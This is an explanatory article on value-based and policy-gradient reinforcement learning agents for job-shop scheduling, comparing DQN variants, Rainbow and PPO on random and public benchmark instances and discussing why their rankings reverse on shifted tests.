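# Why deep reinforcement learning agents that win in training conditions can lose on shifted tests

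## The agents, the scheduling problem and what counts as a shifted test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying them and receiving a numerical reward after each one, without being shown the right decision. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with many layers to choose what to do in the current situation, and training adjusts the network's weights. The approach became known through video games and has since been applied to planning problems such as factory scheduling, where an agent trained on small random problems may later have to handle much larger ones, or ones with a different structure.

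Most agents belong to one of two families. A value-based agent learns to predict the future reward of each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction. A policy-gradient agent directly adjusts its action probabilities to favour actions that brought more reward. Researchers usually rank agents on test problems that resemble the training problems, but the ranking can change when the test does. In *Unraveling the Rainbow*, Corrêa, Jesus and colleagues (2025) trained agents from both families to schedule jobs. Several value-based agents beat the policy-gradient agent on familiar kinds of problem but fell behind it on public benchmarks.

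### The job-shop problem

In the job-shop scheduling problem, each job is a fixed sequence of operations. Each operation needs one particular machine for a known time and cannot start until the previous operation of the same job has finished. A machine handles one operation at a time and cannot interrupt it. The aim is to minimize the makespan, which is the time at which the last job finishes. An instance is one specific set of jobs, and "20×10" means 20 jobs on 10 machines.

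The flexible job-shop problem relaxes one of these rules by allowing each operation to run on any machine from a set of candidates, possibly with different processing times. The scheduler therefore chooses a machine for each operation as well as an order.

A small job-shop instance illustrates the scheduling problem. Job A needs machine 1 for 3 units of time and then machine 2 for 2 units. Job B needs machine 1 for 1 unit and then machine 2 for 4 units. Both jobs need machine 1 at the start.

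| First on machine 1 | A on machine 1 | A on machine 2 | B on machine 1 | B on machine 2 | Makespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job B | 1–4 | 5–7 | 0–1 | 1–5 | 7 |
| Job A | 0–3 | 3–5 | 3–4 | 5–9 | 9 |

No schedule can finish before time 7, because machine 2 has 6 units of work and no job can reach it before time 1. Starting with A leaves machine 2 idle for three units, so the schedule finishes at time 9. The optimality gap is the extra time as a percentage of the reference solution's time, which here is (9 − 7)/7, or 28.6%.

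For larger instances, the reference schedule is often not proven optimal. In *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Song and colleagues gave OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software, an hour for each of their random 20×20 instances, and it found a provably optimal schedule for 4% of them. Without that proof, a gap measures the distance to the best schedule a solver found.

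### Scheduling as a series of rewarded decisions

Training an agent on this problem requires defining states, actions and rewards. Zhang and colleagues define the state as the partial schedule so far. An action schedules the next operation of one job, so each step offers at most one action per job. A 20×10 instance takes 200 decisions. The reward is the negative of the change in a lower bound on the makespan. The bound uses actual times for operations already scheduled and assumes no waiting for the rest.

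In the tiny instance the bound starts at 5, the length of either job without waiting. Suppose the agent starts A, then B, and then places the two operations on machine 2 in the same order. Its rewards are 0, −3, 0 and −1, which sum to −4. Starting with B instead gives 0, −1, 0 and −1, which sum to −2. In both cases the sum is 5 minus the makespan, so maximising reward is the same as minimising makespan. Starting with A is the worse move, but its immediate reward is 0 and the penalty comes one step later.

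An agent therefore has to judge an action by its return, the sum of all later rewards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1, while Corrêa and colleagues used 0.99, which shrinks a penalty that comes 200 decisions later to 13% of its size.

### DQN

A value-based agent tries to learn the optimal action value Q\*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the tiny instance, without discounting, the values at the first decision are −4 for A and −2 for B. An agent that knew these values would pick B without further planning.

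Optimal values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Real problems have far too many states for a table, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to satisfy the rule approximately. This is the deep Q-network, or DQN. In its later standard form, training lowers the loss

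$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^2,$$

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and θ the network's weights. The first two terms are the target. The target contains the network's own prediction for the next state, which is what bootstrapping means, and so an error in one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

Three techniques keep this workable. First, the weights θ⁻ belong to a target network, a copy of the main network that stays frozen for many steps between refreshes, so the target does not move with every update. Second, a replay buffer stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state), and training draws random batches from it. Mnih and colleagues explained that the buffer uses each experience many times, breaks up the correlation between neighbouring steps, and keeps the training data from shifting sharply whenever the agent's behaviour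 changes. For example, if the best action is to move left, an agent without a buffer trains almost entirely on what lies to the left. Third, the agent explores by taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise taking the action with the highest prediction. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of play.

### Six repairs to DQN

**Double Q-learning** deals with the maximum in the target. Predictions contain errors, and a maximum tends to select whichever action has the luckiest error. If all m actions are equally good and their errors are uniform between −1 and 1, the maximum is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average: 0.33 for two actions and 0.82 for ten. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found large overestimates of this kind in DQN on Atari games. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses the main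 network to choose the next action and the target network to evaluate it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big).$$

Since the target network is only an older copy of the main network, their errors are not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial. In a toy experiment, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to exact values at a few sampled states. The more flexible curve passed through every sample but was less accurate at the states in between, where its overestimates were also larger.

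**Prioritized replay** changes which memories the agent trains on. DQN draws them uniformly, however little is left to learn from most of them. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, drew transition i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}},$$

where the priority p grows with the size of the last prediction error on that transition, and α = 0 brings back uniform sampling. A weight of (1/(N·P(i)))^β on each update, with N the number of stored transitions, corrects for the skewed sample. They rejected the simpler rule of always replaying the largest error because the agent would then keep returning to a small part of its experience, which made it prone to overfitting. The probabilistic version softens that concentration without removing it.

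In many states it hardly matters which action the agent takes, yet DQN has to learn a value for each action separately. **Dueling networks**, from Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the last layers into a stream V for the worth of the state and a stream A for the relative advantage of each action:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a'} A(s,a').$$

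Without the subtraction, the network could move any constant from one stream to the other without changing Q. Wang and colleagues tested the design in a corridor world with 5, 10 and 20 actions, where the actions beyond the first five did nothing. The design learned about as fast as an ordinary network with 5 actions, and faster with 10 and 20.

**Noisy networks** replace the random actions. An agent that tosses a fresh coin at every step rarely strings together the long, specific sequence that some rewards require. In a toy problem of Schaul and colleagues the chance was 2⁻ⁿ for a sequence of n steps. Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, put the randomness into the weights instead. An ordinary layer computes y = wx + b with fixed numbers in w and b. In a noisy layer, each of those numbers becomes

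$$\tilde{w}_k = m_k + s_k z_k,$$

where z is random noise with mean zero, and training sets both the centre m and the noise level s. A single draw of noise changes behaviour across many states in a consistent way, and training can turn the noise down where it no longer helps.

**Distributional learning** predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, while DQN predicts only their average, which doesn't distinguish a safe action from a gamble with the same average return. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced the method in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Its best-known version, C51, gives each action a probability for each of 51 fixed return values, called atoms, spaced evenly between a minimum and a maximum. To build a target, the agent takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies its atoms by γ and adds the reward. The resulting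 values no longer line up with the fixed atoms, so a projection step splits the probability of each value between the two neighbouring atoms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives code for this step. With a range from −10 to 10, the atoms are 0.4 apart, and a return of 1.1 sends a quarter of its probability to 0.8 and three quarters to 1.2. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from target to prediction, which measures the mismatch between the two distributions.

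The projection also clips anything outside the range. This is awkward for scheduling because the size of the returns depends on the instance. Corrêa and colleagues had to set the range by hand for each problem type and size, and wrong settings made training unstable. An agent with a range chosen for small instances has no atoms for the bigger penalties in large instances.

**Multi-step targets** add up several real rewards before they bootstrap:

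$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(S_{t+n},a';\theta^-).$$

With a one-step target, each update carries information about a reward back by only one decision, which is slow when an episode has hundreds of decisions. A larger n speeds this up and makes the target depend less on the network's own estimates. It also adds random variation, because the target then depends on whatever the agent did over n steps, including exploratory moves.

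Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined all six and tested the resulting agent on 57 Atari games, scaling scores so that random play was 0% and a human expert was 100%. Rainbow's median score was 223%, against 79% for DQN, and it matched DQN's final level after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. They also tested the agent with one component removed at a time. Removing prioritized replay or multi-step targets hurt performance most, while removing dueling networks or double Q-learning made little difference to the median. All these agents were tested on the same games they were trained on.

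### Policy gradients and PPO

A policy-gradient agent has a network that outputs a probability π(a|s) for each action. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of the others. The usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights is the average of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,\hat{A}_t$$

over recent decisions, where the advantage Â is the return after an action minus the return that the agent expected in that state. In the tiny scheduling instance, suppose the agent starts A or B with probability 0.5 each and makes no mistakes afterwards. It expects a return of −3. Starting B then has an advantage of +1 and starting A one of −1, so training shifts probability towards B.

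The difficulty is how far to shift. Repeated updates on the same batch of experience can change the policy so much that the batch says nothing useful about the new one. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tracks the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of each action and maximises the average of

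$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

with ε = 0.2 as a typical setting (a different ε from the exploration rate above). In the example, the probability of starting B can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 in one round of updates, and beyond that the objective offers no further gain. The minimum makes the limit one-sided. If an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction, the unclipped term applies and pulls it back. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play is 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit.

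The expected return comes from a second learned function, the critic, which estimates the value V(s) of a state. PPO usually trains the critic alongside the policy and computes advantages from terms such as r + γV(s′) − V(s), so it bootstraps, as DQN does. Both families learn values, but DQN uses its estimates to choose actions, while PPO uses them to grade actions during training. PPO also collects a new batch of data with its current policy for each round of training, whereas DQN repeatedly draws on a buffer of older experience.

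### What each agent uses when tested

At test time, the value-based agent computes Q for every available action and takes the action with the highest value. PPO's policy network computes a probability for each action, and in scheduling work the agent normally takes the most probable one, although during training it sampled from these probabilities. The agent no longer needs the critic, but the critic's training may still affect which actions it takes. In the scheduler of Zhang and colleagues, the policy and the critic share their lower layers, so training the critic changed layers that the policy still uses.

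The two kinds of tested agent choose operations in the same way, although they are trained differently. Corrêa and colleagues took an existing PPO scheduling network and turned it into a value-based one by removing the softmax, the final function that converts raw scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves order, so both versions score each eligible operation and take the top one. Adding 100 to every score in a state leaves PPO's probabilities unchanged, so PPO only has to learn the right differences between scores. DQN, the value-based method, has to learn scores that match actual returns, and the size of those returns changes with the instance. In the job-shop instances of Corrêa and colleagues, the average makespan that OR-Tools found rose from 1,216 at 20×10 to 2,267 at 40×10. Value-based agents might therefore transfer less well to new sizes, but this is only a suspicion, because a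 value-based agent whose predictions are all wrong by the same amount still picks the right action.

### Why one network fits every instance size

The Atari version of DQN takes images of a fixed size and has one output per joystick action. A scheduler built like that would work for a single instance size. Graph neural networks avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues draw the partial schedule as a graph with a node for each operation, and with arrows for the order within each job and for the order already settled on each machine. Every node starts with two numbers: whether the operation has a place in the schedule yet, and a lower bound on its completion time. The network then updates each node v from its neighbours,

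$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon^{(k)})\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big),$$

where h is the node's list of numbers, N(v) the set of nodes with an arrow into v, ε here a small adjustable constant, and MLP a small ordinary network. After two rounds, the average over all nodes summarises the whole schedule, and another small network scores each eligible operation from its own numbers and that average.

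These small networks use the same weights for every node, so they can process the 36 operations of a 6×6 instance or the 400 of a 40×10 instance without retraining or changes to the architecture. Corrêa and colleagues used a related design that treats operations and machines as different kinds of node, which suits the flexible problem. The shared weights guarantee that the network produces an answer at any size, but the quality of that answer has to be tested, since sums over more neighbours and later completion times can give the small networks inputs outside the range they were trained on.

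### Kinds of test

Training instances usually come from a generator that produces random problems. For the job-shop problem, Corrêa and colleagues gave each job a random order of machines and drew each processing time uniformly from 1 to 99. An in-distribution test uses new instances of the same size from the same generator. A cross-size test changes the number of jobs or machines. A cross-distribution test changes how the generator draws instances, for example the range of processing times. Either change makes the test out-of-distribution, and many public benchmarks differ from the training instances in both ways.

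Corrêa and colleagues describe all their public benchmarks as coming from distributions unlike the training one. That seems doubtful for Taillard's job-shop instances, because they adopted a generator that Zhang and colleagues based on Taillard's own method. Taillard's instances therefore mainly test how these agents handle different problem sizes. The benchmark of Demirkol and colleagues does change the distribution, because it doubles the range of processing times.

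A shifted test can reveal a generalisation gap, where one agent performs worse than it did in training conditions, or a rank reversal, where agent A beats agent B in training conditions but loses to it on the shifted test. Neither implies the other, as the Rainbow results illustrate. Hessel and colleagues tested their agents from positions taken from human games, as well as from the usual starts, to see how far each agent had overfitted to its own habits of play. This is a mild shift because the games are the same and only the starting points are new.

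| Agent | Usual starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79% | 68% |
| Double DQN with prioritized replay | 140% | 128% |
| Double DQN with dueling networks | 151% | 117% |
| Rainbow | 223% | 153% |

Rainbow lost 70 points, by far the most, and stayed in first place. The dueling agent lost 34 points and fell behind the prioritized one, which lost 12. Only the second case is a rank reversal. (The scores of those two agents come from separate publications, so the swap is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

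In scheduling, a generalisation gap can even be negative. A policy that Zhang and colleagues trained on 30×20 instances had an optimality gap of 29.2% at that size, 22.1% at 50×20 and 9.4% at 100×20. The policy had not become better at scheduling; instances with many jobs per machine tend to be easier, and a simple hand-written rule also improved, from 44.7% to 14.7%. The reference solutions used to calculate the gap also get worse as instances grow, but this cannot explain the whole drop, because the policy's gap was still only 13.6% on public 100×20 instances with known optimal solutions. A change in one agent's score therefore reflects both the agent's weaknesses and the difficulty of the test. Comparing two agents on the same shifted instances removes most of that problem.

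### Two kinds of overfitting

The usual explanation for a loss on shifted tests is overfitting, which takes two forms. Instance overfitting means the agent does well only on the instances it saw in training, so testing it on new instances from the same generator reveals the problem. Distribution overfitting means the agent does well on every instance from the training generator but badly on others, which no in-distribution test can reveal.

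Corrêa and colleagues generated a new training instance at the start of every epoch to reduce overfitting. This is a strong defence against the first condition, because an agent gains little from memorising an instance it won't see again, but it does nothing against the second. From each training run, they kept the version of the network with the lowest average makespan on 100 validation instances, which came from the same generator as the training instances. This procedure would have discarded a version that was slightly worse on those instances but much better on other kinds of problem.

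Distribution overfitting, defined this way, is a pattern of results that can have several causes. The agent may have come to rely on quirks of the generator, its value predictions may go wrong at unfamiliar sizes, or training may never have produced the situations that the new instances contain. Test scores alone cannot separate these causes. An experiment has to change one of them and hold the rest fixed, or at least track the shifted and in-distribution scores through training. If the shifted score gets worse while the in-distribution score is still improving, that is much stronger evidence of overfitting than a single low score.

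## A direct comparison on job-shop scheduling: DQN, its extensions, Rainbow and PPO

Corrêa and colleagues trained nine agents on the job-shop problem and its flexible variant: PPO, plain DQN, six versions of DQN with one extension each, and Rainbow, which combines all six extensions. Research on learned scheduling mostly uses policy-gradient methods, chiefly PPO, and the team knew of no earlier study that systematically tested value-based agents on scheduling problems. In their May 2025 paper, revised that December, they ranked the nine agents on new random instances, larger ones and five public benchmarks.

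### One network for nine agents

The agents share a graph network that Song, Chen and colleagues designed for PPO in *Flexible Job Shop Scheduling via Graph Neural Network and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its graph has one node per operation and one per machine. Links connect each operation to the machines that can process it, and each link stores the processing time. The network first updates its representation of each machine from the operations that might run on it, using learned attention weights to give some operations, such as those due to start soon, more influence. It then updates each operation's representation from the operation's own data, its candidate machines, and the operations just before and after it in the same job. After two rounds of these updates, it summarises the state by averaging the operation representations and the machine representations separately.

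A move pairs an operation with an idle machine. A small network computes one score for each possible move from the numbers for that operation and machine and the summary. A 20×10 job-shop instance has at most 20 possible moves at a time, because every operation has a fixed machine. In the flexible version, the limit is 200.

### Training and testing

Each agent trained separately on five instance sizes, for 3,000 epochs on 6×6, 10×5 and 20×5 and for 5,000 on 15×10 and 20×10. In the flexible problem, each job had 4 to 6 operations with 5 machines, 5 to 7 with 6 machines, and 8 to 12 with 10 machines. Each operation could run on one machine, several or all of them. The generator drew the operation's average processing time between 1 and 20, then varied the time on each machine by up to 20%.

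Each value-based agent solved one new random instance per epoch. PPO trained for as many iterations as the others had epochs, and Corrêa and colleagues report that they left the settings of Song and colleagues unchanged. Under those settings, PPO solves a batch of 20 instances in parallel at each iteration and gets a new batch every 20 iterations. In 3,000 iterations it would therefore train on 3,000 different instances, as many as DQN, but solve each of them 20 times, producing 60,000 complete schedules against DQN's 3,000. DQN makes up some of the difference by reusing experience from its replay buffer, which held 20,000 transitions, or about 555 schedules at 6×6 and 100 at 20×10.

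The discount factor differed too. Song and colleagues set it to 1 for PPO, whereas the value-based agents used 0.99, which could worsen their performance on large instances.

Tuning, however, may have favoured the value-based agents. Corrêa and colleagues tuned these agents by hand, concentrating on the larger instances, where training was less stable, whereas Song and colleagues had tuned PPO only on 10×5 flexible instances. Even so, some extensions were hard to train. On the job-shop problem, training had trouble converging when multi-step targets used more than two rewards, so the multi-step agent used two there and four on the flexible problem.

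Corrêa and colleagues validated each network every ten epochs to choose which version to keep, then tested the chosen versions on 100 new instances of each size. They gave OR-Tools 45 minutes per instance to find a reference solution. For these random instances, the gap is the percentage by which a method's average makespan exceeds that of OR-Tools. On 6×6 job-shop instances, for example, PPO averaged 567.65 and OR-Tools 499.72, a gap of 13.59%.

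Most of the value-based agents took less time to train than PPO, and plain, dueling and prioritized DQN took about 20% less. Only multi-step DQN and Rainbow took longer.

### Random job-shop instances

The first five columns show how each agent performed on new instances of the size it trained on. The last two show how the agents trained on 20×10 instances performed on other sizes.

| Job-shop gap, % (lowest in bold) | 6×6 | 10×5 | 20×5 | 15×10 | 20×10 | 30×10 | 40×10 |
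|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 13.59 | 10.14 | 2.25 | **15.47** | **13.51** | **6.84** | **4.40** |
| DQN | 11.09 | 8.97 | 1.94 | 17.19 | 17.35 | 10.66 | 5.28 |
| Double | **9.87** | 9.13 | **1.77** | 18.15 | 16.03 | 10.30 | 5.71 |
| Prioritized | 10.86 | 11.29 | 2.55 | 17.53 | 15.53 | 9.78 | 6.25 |
| Dueling | 10.43 | **8.27** | 1.99 | 16.81 | 17.89 | 11.16 | 7.02 |
| Noisy | 11.06 | 9.61 | 3.52 | 17.76 | 15.37 | 8.59 | 7.21 |
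| Distributional | 10.49 | 8.58 | 3.02 | 16.97 | 14.32 | 8.36 | 4.48 |
| Multi-step | 11.07 | 9.59 | 2.44 | 18.03 | 16.95 | 8.74 | 5.17 |
| Rainbow | 10.87 | 9.72 | 3.75 | 18.29 | 15.83 | 10.00 | 5.72 |

PPO came last at 6×6 and first at 20×10. In the validation curves during training, PPO had difficulty converging on the small instances but converged faster and more steadily than most value-based agents on the large ones. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the training instances even when the test distribution is not shifted.

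PPO's last place at 6×6 is also better supported than the ranking of the other eight agents. Their average makespans ranged from 549 to 555, a difference of about 1%, while PPO's was more than 2% above the worst of these. The paper gives one figure per agent and size and doesn't report variation across repeated training runs, so small differences in rank are weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

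Rainbow, which combines six extensions of DQN, didn't perform best at any problem size and came last at 20×5 and 15×10. It had nearly tripled DQN's median score on Atari, but it brought no comparable gain here. Corrêa and colleagues also doubt that the small improvements from single extensions justify the work of implementing them.

On the random job-shop instances, PPO's average gap over all seven sizes was 8.18%, and distributional DQN's was the second lowest at 8.61%. That average pools makespans, so the 40×10 instances count about four and a half times as much as the 6×6 ones. If every size counts equally, both agents average 9.46%, so PPO's overall lead comes from the greater weight of the large instances.

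### Random flexible instances

| Flexible job-shop gap, % (lowest in bold) | 6×6 | 10×5 | 20×5 | 15×10 | 20×10 | 30×10 | 40×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.35 | 14.38 | 11.12 | **9.30** | 5.11 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| DQN | 14.62 | 15.78 | 10.88 | 10.40 | 4.20 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Double | 13.84 | 14.68 | 9.94 | 11.06 | 4.79 | 2.28 | 2.83 |
| Prioritized | 15.39 | 14.44 | 11.17 | 9.95 | 5.00 | 1.97 | 2.31 |
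| Dueling | **13.60** | **13.35** | 9.42 | 10.87 | 5.96 | 2.95 | 3.44 |
| Noisy | 13.78 | 14.23 | 10.99 | 9.95 | 4.65 | 1.75 | 2.11 |
| Distributional | 14.02 | 14.21 | 13.96 | 9.89 | 3.79 | 2.37 | 5.18 |
| Multi-step | 18.09 | 15.26 | **8.97** | 11.26 | **3.76** | **1.41** | **1.96** |
| Rainbow | 15.17 | 15.29 | 13.05 | 11.55 | 5.03 | 2.46 | 3.04 |

When operations can run on several machines, PPO loses most of its advantage. It won only at 15×10. Six of the eight value-based agents had a better average than PPO over the seven sizes, and they still do when every size is weighted equally.

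Discounting may contribute to the weakness of value-based agents on large job-shop instances, but it can't be the whole explanation. Flexible instances at 20×10 need about 200 decisions on average, as many as job-shop instances of that size, so discounting shrinks distant penalties about equally in both problems. Yet PPO came first on the job-shop instances and eighth on the flexible ones.

The multi-step agent's ranking depended heavily on training size. It was the worst of the nine agents when they were trained on 6×6 flexible instances, but the best when they were trained on 20×10 instances.

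### The same generator at larger sizes

The 30×10 and 40×10 tests change only the number of jobs and otherwise use the same generator rules. Every job-shop agent had a smaller gap at 40×10 than at 20×10, as expected with more jobs per machine.

PPO stayed first on the job-shop problem, but its lead almost disappeared. At 40×10, it averaged 2,366.3 and distributional DQN averaged 2,368.1. The order below them changed a good deal. Noisy DQN fell from third at 20×10 and 30×10 to last at 40×10, while plain DQN rose from eighth to fourth.

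On the flexible problem, distributional DQN fell from second place at the training size of 20×10 to fifth at 30×10 and last at 40×10. Its gap grew from 3.79% to 5.18%, while the gap of every other agent shrank. Plain DQN, which it had beaten at the training size, finished ahead of it at 2.63%, although only the instance size had changed. One possible cause is the fixed range of returns in the distributional method, but the same method stayed second at both larger sizes on the job-shop problem. Multi-step DQN led at all three sizes, so an agent can also keep its advantage when the instances double in size.

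### The public benchmarks

Some benchmarks depart further from the training conditions than others. Taillard generated the instances in *Benchmarks for basic scheduling problems* by the same rules as the training generator, but they have 15 or 20 machines and up to 100 jobs, so even the smallest is larger than any the agents trained on. For most sizes, he also selected for difficulty, generating 50 instances and keeping the ten that seemed hardest to solve with a search heuristic.

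Demirkol's benchmark has a doubled range of processing times. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) lists 80 instances in it, from 20×15 upwards. Lawrence's instances are much closer to the training sizes. *Residual Scheduling* (2023) lists 40 of them, from 10×5 to 30×10.

The other two benchmarks, Brandimarte and Dauzère, are for the flexible job-shop problem. Brandimarte has only ten instances, ranging in size from 10×6 to 20×15. Song and colleagues based their generator of flexible instances on Brandimarte's procedure, but they describe the benchmark's distribution as significantly different from their own.

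Corrêa and colleagues tested the agents trained on 6×6, 10×5 and 20×10, which had performed better on average than those trained on the other two sizes. These are the results for the 6×6 agents, next to their in-distribution gaps:

| Trained on 6×6, gap in % (lowest in bold) | New 6×6 job-shop | Taillard | Demirkol | Lawrence | New 6×6 flexible | Brandimarte | Dauzère |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
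| PPO | 13.59 | **18.97** | 26.89 | 15.45 | 16.35 | 24.75 | 10.19 |
| DQN | 11.09 | 21.30 | 30.08 | **10.48** | 14.62 | 29.70 | 14.42 |
| Double | **9.87** | 19.48 | 29.70 | 14.31 | 13.84 | 29.66 | 10.05 |
| Prioritized | 10.86 | 20.81 | **26.80** | 12.66 | 15.39 | 26.54 | 12.47 |
| Dueling | 10.43 | 21.23 | 27.74 | 13.28 | **13.60** | 30.94 | **9.93** |
| Noisy | 11.06 | 22.62 | 32.04 | 14.06 | 13.78 | 27.16 | 12.20 |
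| Distributional | 10.49 | 26.88 | 37.40 | 17.61 | 14.02 | 27.16 | 12.52 |
| Multi-step | 11.07 | 25.23 | 33.26 | 16.91 | 18.09 | 31.28 | 16.93 |
| Rainbow | 10.87 | 23.62 | 35.13 | 12.77 | 15.17 | **24.39** | 12.18 |

The benchmark gaps are relative to the best known solutions and seem to be averages of the gaps on single instances. PPO's average makespan on Taillard, 2,748.95, is 16.8% above the average of the best known makespans, 2,354.16, but its reported gap is 18.97%. The averaging method determines which agent ranks first in some close comparisons. On Demirkol, prioritized DQN has the lowest gap, but PPO has the lowest average makespan by about three units in 5,900.

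The PPO policies of Zhang and colleagues, trained separately for each size up to 30×20, had an average gap of about 27% over Taillard's eight size groups, and the best hand-written rule they tested averaged about 40%. An agent trained only on 6×6 instances could therefore match or beat those policies. Even distributional DQN, last of the nine at 26.88%, was about level with them, so the agents that lose on the shifted tests still schedule far better than simple rules do.

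### Where the ranking reverses

PPO's ranking changed most clearly between the training distribution and Taillard. Trained on 6×6 instances, it ranked last of the nine agents in distribution but first on Taillard, while distributional DQN fell from third to last. PPO's average makespan was 2.8% longer than distributional DQN's on new 6×6 instances, but on Taillard distributional DQN's was 7.9% longer than PPO's. PPO also beat distributional DQN on Demirkol and Lawrence, so the reversal doesn't depend on one set of instances.

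The reversal is much weaker between PPO and double DQN. Double DQN was the best agent on in-distribution 6×6 instances and came second on the Taillard benchmark, with an average makespan only half a percent longer than PPO's.

Plain DQN and double DQN also reversed order on the Lawrence benchmark. Plain DQN rose from eighth in distribution to first, at 10.48%, while double DQN fell from first to sixth. PPO ranked only seventh on Lawrence, which has the smallest instances of the job-shop benchmarks. Corrêa and colleagues take this as further evidence that PPO's advantage grows with problem size.

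On the flexible problem, the dueling network dropped from first in distribution to second-last on Brandimarte, at 30.94%, while Rainbow rose from sixth to first and PPO from eighth to second. Brandimarte has only ten instances, so a few bad schedules could account for much of these changes. By average makespan, the dueling network ranks third-last there, because plain DQN is worse. The dueling network came first on Dauzère, whose instances were also new to it, so its poor result on Brandimarte was not a general failure outside the training distribution.

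The agents trained on other sizes help to separate what is stable from what may be luck. These were the winners on each benchmark:

| Trained on | Taillard | Demirkol | Lawrence | Brandimarte | Dauzère |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | PPO, 18.97% | Prioritized, 26.80% | DQN, 10.48% | Rainbow, 24.39% | Dueling, 9.93% |
| 10×5 | PPO, 17.79% | PPO, 23.64% | Distributional, 10.32% | PPO, 25.47% | PPO, 8.28% |
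| 20×10 | PPO, 17.80% | PPO, 23.90% | PPO, 9.99% | Multi-step, 26.15% | Multi-step, 8.90% |

PPO won eight of these fifteen comparisons, but only one of six on new instances of the three training sizes. In distribution, it ranked last when trained on 6×6 instances, eighth on 10×5 and first on 20×10. On Taillard, it ranked first at all three training sizes, and its gap hardly changed between them. A researcher who chose an agent by its results on small instances would therefore have rejected PPO, even though it did best on Taillard.

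Distributional DQN's poor result is less consistent across training sizes. The version trained on 10×5 was second in distribution, third on Taillard at 19.62%, and first on Lawrence. The version trained on 20×10 was second both in distribution and on Taillard. If predicting a distribution of returns made agents transfer badly, these versions should have transferred badly too. Something specific to the 6×6 training or to that run seems to have contributed. Plain DQN also fell when trained on 10×5, from third in distribution to last on Taillard at 28.54%.

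At 20×10, PPO ranked first on the job-shop problem in distribution, at both larger sizes and on all three benchmarks. Multi-step DQN did the same on the flexible job-shop problem.

### The explanations offered

Corrêa and colleagues offer one explanation for the difference between the two problems and another for the losses on benchmarks. The first is variance, or how much the learning signal fluctuates from one sample of experience to the next. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO usually have higher variance than value-based ones. In the job-shop problem, the machine for each operation is fixed and there are few moves to choose from, so the extra variance may do PPO less harm and let it learn a better policy. The flexible problem adds a choice of machine to every decision, so the lower variance of value-based methods may help more there.

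They suggested this only as a possibility and did not measure variance. It does not fit well with the 6×6 results, where an agent never has more than six moves to choose from and PPO still came last. PPO also completed many more schedules in training than the value-based agents and, with the original settings, did not discount later rewards, so its results can't be attributed to the policy-gradient method alone.

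They report that double and prioritized DQN generally did better than plain DQN on the job-shop benchmarks, while other extensions that had done well on familiar instances tended to do worse. On the flexible problem, plain DQN generally beat the other agents on Brandimarte, although it was seventh among the agents trained on 6×6. They explain the benchmark losses by concluding that some variants "may overfit to specific features of the training data".

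This can hardly be instance overfitting, because the value-based agents got a new instance every epoch. The replay buffer did reuse old transitions, but agents that had merely memorised them would have done badly on the 100 new test instances, and the value-based agents did well on those. PPO solved each training instance 20 times, so it had more opportunity to memorise, yet it was the agent that rose on the benchmarks.

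The claim must therefore refer to distribution overfitting. The benchmark scores are consistent with that, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test it. They tracked only validation scores during training, and they did not change the generator's rules while keeping the instance size fixed.

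## How far the in-distribution ranking predicts the shifted one

With nine agents, three training sizes and five benchmarks, a few large reversals could occur by chance. A rank correlation uses all nine agents at once and measures how well their in-distribution order predicts their order on a benchmark. Corrêa and colleagues published no correlations, but the tables in their May 2025 paper contain the numbers needed to calculate them.

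### Correlating two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation compares the rank of each agent on one test with its rank on another:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where n is the number of agents and d the difference between an agent's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same on both tests, −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. For nine agents the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/120.

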